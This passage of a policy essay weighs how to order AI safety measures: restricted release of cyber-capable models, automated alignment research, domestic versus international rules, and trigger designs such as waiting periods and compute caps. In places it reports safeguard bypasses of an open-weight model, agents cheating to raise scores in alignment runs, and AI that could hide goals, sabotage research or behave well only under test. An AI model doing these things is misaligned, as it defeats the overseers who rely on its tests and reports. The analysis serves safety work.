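The principle is hard to apply when the same technology can both protect and harm. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps a company fix them and a criminal exploit them, so nobody can build the protective version first. But the developer can choose who gets the model first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, to about 50 organizations that maintain important software and withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that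 these organizations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations.

This head start ends, at the latest, when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. In October 2026, Barry reported for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and Mythos Preview (165). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

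Defenders probably had less time than that, because Epoch counted back from October and GLM-5.3 was already public by then. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai would publish the weights in two weeks, after giving selected security partners access. That would be less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of tests.

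Neither five months nor seven was long enough for the repairs. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. It expected to confirm nearly 3,900 such flaws in the code it had already scanned. Even if all 530 reports date from the six and a half weeks after the launch, reporting 3,900 at that pace would take about 11 months. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, which was all the extra time Z.ai allowed.

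Even after developers fix the code, users remain exposed until they install the fix. Publishing the fix can also help attackers, because anyone who studies it can work out what the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

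Hurrying also has drawbacks. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. They also mention outages at several large organizations that month as a possible sign that rushed fixes were breaking things.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the head start mattered so much. In October he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April, pointing out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible change. After a wave of serious disclosures later that month, he largely kept to this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but admitted he was nervous about it. He notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. But the calm after GLM-5.3's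 release is weak evidence about April, because defenders had spent the months in between fixing flaws.

If defenders can expect a head start of five months or more, a developer should restrict access to a dangerous model at first. Governments and companies should use that time to speed up the slow part of defense, by paying for software maintainers and getting updates installed faster. If attackers will have the same capability almost immediately, restricting the model mostly holds back the defenders who don't have access. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought in June that this was already the case. In that situation, every defender needs the tools at once, along with protections that don't depend on any particular fix, such as multi-factor authentication.

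The right advice therefore depends on the length of the lag, which has been shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the slightly older open models it tested four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag is shorter on general tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on December 3. Software companies usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days while they fix it. If the lag in cybersecurity were also 93 days, defenders who found a flaw on the first day of the lag would have only three days to spare.

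### Safety research or dangerous AI first

AI systems may become good at alignment research before they become too dangerous to use for it. If so, people could leave the hardest problems until AI can do the research as well as top human experts. The philosopher Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* why many people hope for this order. Making superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. With AI that good, people could achieve at least as much as they would have alone, and much faster.

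*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) criticizes a plan of this kind. Under the plan, AI agents would gather the evidence that each new generation of agents is safe, do more of the research with each generation, and take charge once they outperformed people at all of it. The evidence could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent were trying to deceive anyone, and researchers would then trust a dangerous system because the research looked good.

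Results from 2026 favor the hopeful view for problems that have a reliable test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten alignment failures, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, to fix in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five tests, and it fell to zero if the model failed to improve on any of them.

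The improvement carried over to a hidden test for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human ideas closed 20 percent. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. The comparison favored the agents, though, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

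Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could test fixes with a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents also outperformed people on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. That problem was also well specified, but much alignment research has no score to improve, and researchers have to judge which ideas are worth trying.

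AI does much worse at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. They estimated that experienced researchers agree 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40 and 60 percent nineteen times out of twenty, so Claude Fable 5's score could be partly or wholly luck. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the human raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model did little thinking and couldn't search the web. A test without these limits might narrow the gap.

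Two other tests found the same weakness, however. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Differing from human researchers isn't necessarily a fault, but expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the most unusual ones worst. Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's work. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models did well at coding and data analysis but badly at designing informative experiments.

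AI may therefore speed up safety research on problems that have reliable tests long before it speeds up the rest. Suppose people alone would need 42 months for the first part and 18 months for the second. AI does the first part ten times as fast, in about four months, but can't help with the second. If dangerous AI arrives 12 months after this automated researcher, people can't leave the second part to AI. To finish in time, they have to start it at least six months before the automated researcher exists.

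People should therefore give AI the work that computers can score, and spend their own time on the problems that computers can't, including how to build better tests. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single benchmark didn't carry over to others, so each failure needs several benchmarks. If AI's judgment caught up with that of researchers before AI became dangerous, people could let it choose the problems as well. To show that it had caught up, a model would have to match experienced researchers on a much larger set of proposals, and the projects it chose would then have to produce results that held up.

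Even work with clear scores needs watching. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organization Arcadia Impact, which each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often came away with the wrong impression. The models sometimes cheated blatantly to raise a score, and the researchers couldn't easily predict when. If cheating regularly got past the checks, people would have to go back to doing some of this work themselves.

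### International agreement or domestic law first

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China coordinate before there is any serious domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published a few weeks later by members of the same group, suggests that the opposite order may be better in reality. It proposes that the United States might begin by slowing its own companies and then try to extend the rules to other countries.

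The case for reaching an agreement before slowing down is that a rival could overtake a country that slows down alone. A country that hasn't yet slowed down can also offer to do so in return for the other side's restraint. But negotiators need time to settle the terms and the inspections, and companies in both countries can continue at full speed until they do.

Lifland and colleagues reply that rules on American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers can distill American models (train their own models on the outputs) and steal methods or weights, so weaker American models would leave them less to copy. The US government could also start at once, with almost no preparation and without China's consent.

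They would start with the simplest rule and work toward better ones that are harder to run:

- The government could temporarily forbid companies to improve their most capable models.
- It could require companies to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research, which would leave 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all of that safety work, so auditors wouldn't need to judge whether it was really about safety.
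- Instead of setting those minimums, it could let companies use a model for AI research only once the model was, say, nine months old.
- Outside assessors could estimate the danger directly and hold each company to a limit, such as a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month.

The last, a cap on a hazard rate, would still allow an 11 percent risk over one year and 21 percent over two. The nine-month rule might leave American companies doing their research with weaker models than anyone in China could download, because the best open-weight model is Chinese and only about three months behind the best closed ones on general tests.

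How serious this is depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. Gan assumes that most of it does, but nobody has measured the true share. A modest American slowdown would test this. If Chinese progress also slowed and Chinese models stayed about three months behind, slowing down at home first would look right. If China kept its old pace and closed the gap, the United States would need an agreement before slowing any further.

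Other groups propose different first steps. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance, so that an agreement is possible if both sides come to want one. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to begin by stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls, which might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It thinks this lead would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. A longer lead would give the leader more time to slow down alone, but China might refuse a deal that kept it in second place.

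The choice also depends on when TED-AI arrives. If it arrives before 2028, which Lifland and colleagues now consider about as likely as not, an agreement that took three years to negotiate would come too late, and only domestic rules could be ready. If it arrives in 2035, there is time to seek an agreement first.

### Early or late arrival

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord discussed how to plan for a danger whose date is uncertain. He explained that people who work on a danger shortly before it arrives can see it clearly, while people who start decades ahead see it less clearly and may solve the wrong problem. But starting early also has advantages. Early workers can set a field's direction while it is still easy to change. They can recruit others and improve their own skills, which makes all their later work better. Some research also has to go through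 many steps in order, and adding people later won't make it much faster.

If the danger is distant, it makes sense to build up people and institutions first, and if it is near, to work directly on the problem. This advice is hard to follow when the date is unknown. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that, other things being equal, people should prefer work on risks that might come early. One more person's work adds more if AI comes soon, because far fewer others will have worked on its dangers by then.

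Suppose each doubling of the total work done before AI arrives brings the same benefit. Suppose also that AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving early, after 1,000 person-years of work, and an 80 percent chance of arriving late, after 20,000. An extra person-year aimed at the early case is then worth five times as much as one aimed at the late case, because 0.2/1,000 is five times 0.8/20,000. Aiming at the early case would be better as long as it had more than about a 5 percent chance. The advantage would shrink as more people worked on the early case, and would vanish once that work reached 5,000 person-years.

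Ord thinks something like this may already have happened among people who work on AI risk full time. In *Broad timelines*, he urges governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he suspects that the specialists are betting on one rather than just hedging against it. He thinks they undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or rising to a senior position in government. Giving What We Can, which Ord and William MacAskill started in 2009 and whose members pledge part of their income to charity, has gained more than 10,000 members in 17 years.

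Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time, since the best option is often several times better than the next. If a slow project is worth three times as much as a quick one, it is the better choice when the chance of having enough time is above one in three. With Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, the slow project is still worth 2.4 times as much. If the deadline is TED-AI, Lifland and colleagues put the chance that it hasn't arrived before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, and the chance of having a full five years is lower. These newer forecasts make the choice much closer, since the slow project would be worth at most 1.05 to 1.95 times as much as the quick one.

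A later arrival also changes which policies make sense. By 2035 the United States will have a different president, and different companies may lead the industry. Ord warns that export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry by then. Anthropic's plan to extend the American lead would therefore suit an arrival in 2028 better than one in 2035. Ord advises anyone planning for the later date to rely less on the details of today's politics and consider approaches that couldn't work yet.

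Individuals don't have to split their time in proportion to the probabilities. A legislative aide who can get a rule passed next year and a student choosing a doctorate can each do what suits them, as long as the group covers both cases. Funders can see the whole group's work, so they are best placed to notice when too few people are working on one case. The table lists the advice for each assumed order and the evidence that should change it.

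| Assumption | What to do first | Evidence that would reverse the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders get a dangerous capability five months or more before attackers | Restrict access, and use the time to fix flaws and install the fixes | Open-weight models match the best closed ones within about three months, or someone steals a closed model |
| Attackers get it at about the same time | Give every defender the tools, and rely on protections that work without a specific fix | The lag grows again, and maintainers fix flaws faster than AI finds them |
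| AI can judge safety research well before it is dangerous | Let AI choose problems as well as solve them, and have people check the results | Models keep doing worse than experienced researchers at judging proposals, or cheat without researchers noticing |
| AI becomes dangerous before its judgment is good | Give AI the work with reliable tests, and have people start on the rest now | A model matches experienced researchers on a large test, and the projects it chooses succeed |
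| Rivals would overtake a country that slowed down alone | Negotiate an agreement before passing strict domestic rules | Chinese progress slows when American progress does |
| Rivals depend on copying the leader | Pass domestic rules, then extend them to other countries | China closes the gap at its old pace after an American slowdown |
| Powerful AI arrives within about three years | Choose projects that pay off quickly and work through existing institutions | AI's speedup of research fades, or a shortage of chips slows progress |
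| Powerful AI arrives in the mid-2030s or later | Train people, found research fields, and prepare policies for a different political world | AI takes over most of the research at a leading company |

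## How can rules be written when nobody knows the order?

A funder who bets on the wrong order of events can move the money the following year. A legislature has much more trouble changing course, because it writes its assumptions into laws that may stay in force for decades. It can protect itself by choosing carefully what triggers a rule. A rule can take effect on a set date, or when somebody measures a certain capability, amount of compute or level of risk. It can also forbid companies to take one step until they have finished another.

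### A date on the calendar

Rules that take effect on a set date need no measurements, and companies can plan for them. But a lawmaker who picks a date has to guess when the danger will arrive. With the hazard of 0.30 a year from the earlier illustration, a rule that starts in two years has a 45 percent chance of coming after the dangerous capability. If the date slips by a year, the chance rises to 59 percent.

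Legal deadlines often slip, so the EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules, days before they were due to apply, was not unusual. The REAL ID Act of 2005 told US federal agencies to stop accepting identity cards that didn't meet a new standard. Enforcement was due to begin in May 2025, 17 years after the first deadline (Sylvester, 2024). Agencies missed more than 1,400 of the deadlines that Congress set them between 1995 and 2014, which was over half.

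Lawmakers can attach consequences to missed deadlines. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, describes two methods, court orders and "hammer provisions", which are harsh defaults that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. In 1984, for example, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and banned burying the waste untreated if the agency didn't. An AI law could bar companies from training larger models after a certain date unless the regulator has published its testing standards. Companies would then want the regulator to finish on time, though they could still lobby the legislature to move the date.

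### If-then commitments

Companies wrote the first trigger rules for frontier AI. In 2024 the researcher Holden Karnofsky described them as if-then commitments: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place and will hold the model back until they are. For example, a company might test each new model for the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If a model comes close, the company needs safeguards that stop users from getting such help and security that prevents theft of the weights.

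Rules can be tied to a capability instead of a date, so people don't have to agree on a forecast first. Someone who expects the capability in 2040 can accept the same commitment as someone who expects it next year, because it requires little until the capability is near. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025. In the first version, from August 2024, every policy METR studied used thresholds for capabilities such as helping with biological weapons or automating AI research.

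Anthropic's policy worked fairly well while its threshold was close. Making a model hard to trick into helping with weapons takes work from many departments that have other priorities, and a written company goal gave them a common reason to do it.

The tests gave less guidance than the policy's designers had hoped. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping novices build such weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. An if-then commitment needs a clear threshold, but the evidence fell in a wide gray zone between low and high risk. A company that stopped in that zone would have to persuade its rivals to stop too, using evidence that it didn't find conclusive itself.

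The next thresholds were harder to prepare for. Staff generally understood them to require security that could protect the model weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and people working on the policy saw no realistic way to be ready by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not.

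Supporters of the change say a careful company that stops alone only helps less careful ones. The original 2023 design for such policies already let a company continue if its rivals did, as long as it said openly that continuing wasn't safe. Anthropic had also always been able to revise its policy. Still, it withdrew the promise when keeping it began to look expensive, which is when the promise would have mattered. A law could solve part of this problem by binding a company's domestic rivals too.

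### Thresholds that age

Testers can measure a model's capabilities only after the model exists. Regulators can learn about compute earlier, because a company must plan and pay for a large training run in advance, and big data centers are hard to hide. Lawmakers have therefore used compute as a stand-in for danger. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls in the class with the strictest duties. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26.

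A law with a fixed compute threshold would come to miss some dangerous models and cover many harmless ones. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would then take about 4 × 10^24 in 2029, which is below both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. Meanwhile, Gan notes that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, a developer using 10^25 operations today would pass 10^26 in 20 months, even if its models were well behind the best by then.

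The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add models that fall below it. But officials can only do this well if they can judge capabilities directly, which compute thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

### One step before another

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that staff can use the model for safety and security work immediately, and that the company's chief executive describes the step as an experiment. Amodei proposes that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

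The rule gives people some time to examine a model before it helps design its successor. This matters because a model with hidden goals could try to pass them on. The rule works the same way whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2040.

Critics say the 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models lie between today's AI and one that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six waits would add up to 84 days of delay, but only if no progress happened during them. In practice the company would keep working with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, accounted for this using the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by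 37 days.

Lifland used the group's modeling to estimate the effect on two earlier milestones. The table's last column is from Gould and Bostock, and its second figure is for a wait of exactly 60 days.

| Length of the wait | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3½ to 5 months | 126 days |

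The delay can be longer than the wait because a model that starts work late also delays the next one. But none of these figures is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing.

Lifland's estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could improve its model in many small steps, none large enough to trigger the wait. Closing that loophole would require measuring how much better each version is, so an ordering rule would still need a threshold.

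The AI Futures Project suggests a lag of about nine months. Lifland and colleagues argue that this would both lengthen the takeoff and postpone the point at which the AI systems doing the research are able to sabotage it. But gaining a full year might require a much longer lag. In Gan's scenario, a 21-month lag delays development by 12 months, partly because compute keeps growing whichever model the researchers use. Enforcing any lag requires auditors who can see which model is doing capability research.

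The 14-day version is still useful as practice, as Lifland says. Once a company has worked out which projects count as capability research, it can lengthen the wait without starting from scratch. Amodei has said Anthropic may lengthen its wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between the 14 days he adopted and the 60 to 90 he recommends to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait whatever its rivals do.

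Anthropic has also combined a date with a condition. It moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January at the earliest, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the condition.

### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

A government could also slow AI development by limiting how much compute companies use for it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that, starting in January 2027, companies use at most 15 percent of their compute for capability research, compared with 64 percent at the company in their example. Each company would log all the work on its chips, sort it by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a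 year. They think this probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up more durable measures.

Some who propose limits on capability research admit that nobody has a crisp definition of it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks such limits look fairly easy to game.

Even a perfectly enforced cap on compute doesn't determine the level of danger. Gan compares such a cap with a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. If a regulator fixes how a company divides its compute, how well safety research goes affects the risk but not the dates of the milestones. If the regulator caps the risk instead, a company whose safety research goes badly has to slow down and reaches the milestones later.

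Gan's 12-month pause is a simple example of a fixed allocation. It lasts 12 months whatever happens, but the remaining risk more than doubles if safety research is half as productive as he estimates.

Governments want to promise low risk, but they also want to limit the delay because a rival may catch up. Gan calculates when both are possible. His takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and he allows 12 months of delay, so the company has 30 months. The hazard ceiling is 0.049 a month, shared among three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To meet the ceiling, safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times.

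If the company put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take nearly three months, and the whole job 17.2 months. Less productive research takes proportionally longer. If a is the productivity of safety research as a fraction of Gan's estimate, the company needs at least 17.2/a months, and this has to fit into 30:

17.2 / a ≤ 30, so a ≥ 0.57

If productivity is half the estimate, the company needs more than 34 months, and no rule can keep both promises. Changing when the company pauses or how it divides the compute doesn't help.

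A productivity of 0.57 may not be enough either, because a company that devotes everything to safety research never develops the final model. Gan found a plan that works at 0.69. The company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late and puts all its spare compute into safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan estimates, customers lose only 4.1 percent under another version of the plan. It is not known whether any rule works between 0.57 and 0.69.

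Nobody has measured this productivity, and a regulator who can't rule out a figure below 0.57 should decide in advance which promise to break, the ceiling or the deadline. If a rival is a year behind and determined to race, the regulator will probably keep the deadline, and the public should know that the ceiling is only a target. If the main rivals have signed an agreement, the regulator can keep the ceiling and move the deadline.

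### Launching when the tests allow it

A ceiling on risk also requires someone to measure the risk. Bostrom models how much even weak tests can help. In his model, nobody knows how dangerous an AGI-ready system is when it first exists. The chance that launching it causes a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work lowers the risk, and researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five.

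Bayes' rule gives the estimated risk after each set of results. The table leaves out the safety work between the tests to isolate what the tests contribute.

| Test results | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| One pass | 20% |
| Two passes | 12% |
| Three passes | 9% |
| One failure | 80% |
| One pass and one failure | 50% |

The first pass is the most informative because it makes the highest levels of risk very unlikely. Later passes add much less, since systems with risks of 1, 5 and 20 percent all pass most of the time. After twenty passes in a row, the estimated risk would still be about 2 percent. A regulator who wants to be sure the risk is lower than that needs a more sensitive test, since repeating this one takes far too long.

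With such tests available, the best plan is a policy for what to do after each result, rather than a launch date. In Bostrom's calculations, the best policy usually leads to a launch within a year or two unless the system started out very dangerous, and to a longer wait when tests keep failing. A fixed pause can't adjust to test results, so it delays a safe system for as long as a dangerous one.

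Bostrom stresses that the tests are useful only if the people in charge act on the results, and Anthropic's change of policy is a reason to doubt that a company in a race always will. The model also assumes that a dangerous system can't recognize a test and behave well until launch. Real systems might be able to, in which case a string of passes would be much weaker evidence of safety than the table suggests.

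### Building the capacity first

Most of these rules depend on officials who can judge models, and governments have few such officials. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should build that ability now and avoid heavy regulation until they know it is needed. They propose hiring experts, arranging secure testing and information-sharing, and giving agencies flexible legal powers. The strategy is "radical" because of how much it would spend. If AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they argue, a measure is worth funding even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money will be wasted.

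One argument against early rules is that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Rules also tend to stay in place, so a bad early choice is hard to undo.

They want governments to regulate when it becomes clear that regulation is needed, which is itself a vague trigger. Anthropic spent nine months and ran a large trial without settling whether one specific risk was high. A government that waits for clear evidence about AI in general could wait until the danger has arrived. Winter and Bullock warn that if governments start building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable, the time for a proportionate response will probably have passed. The same warning applies to laws, which also take years.

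Preparation gets a rule in place in time only if there is enough warning. Suppose preparation cuts the time needed to pass and enforce a rule from three years to one. If clear evidence appears 18 months before a dangerous capability, a prepared government finishes six months early and an unprepared one finishes 18 months late. If the evidence appears only six months before, both finish late. Faster AI research makes short warnings more likely. Leicht observes that legislating becomes difficult once passing a bill takes longer than developing a new generation of models.

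In their April 2026 essay, Winter and Bullock assumed only a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. They accept that preparation may no longer be enough if such AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. After METR's findings and the summer's break-ins, those conditions are much closer to being met.

Leicht expects politicians to try to slow AI down before long, and thinks that without a well-designed method they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a company or banning new models. This is a reason to write the method down early, even if it starts out weak. Audited reports on compute are a good candidate, because almost any later rule about pace would need them and they don't slow anyone down alone. Another candidate is a short waiting period that an agency can lengthen.

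A legislature could also bar new frontier models from capability research for 90 days by default, and let the agency shorten the wait only after testing the model. A slow regulator would then hold companies back instead of leaving them free to proceed. An understaffed agency would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, so the legislature would have to fund testers before the rule took effect.
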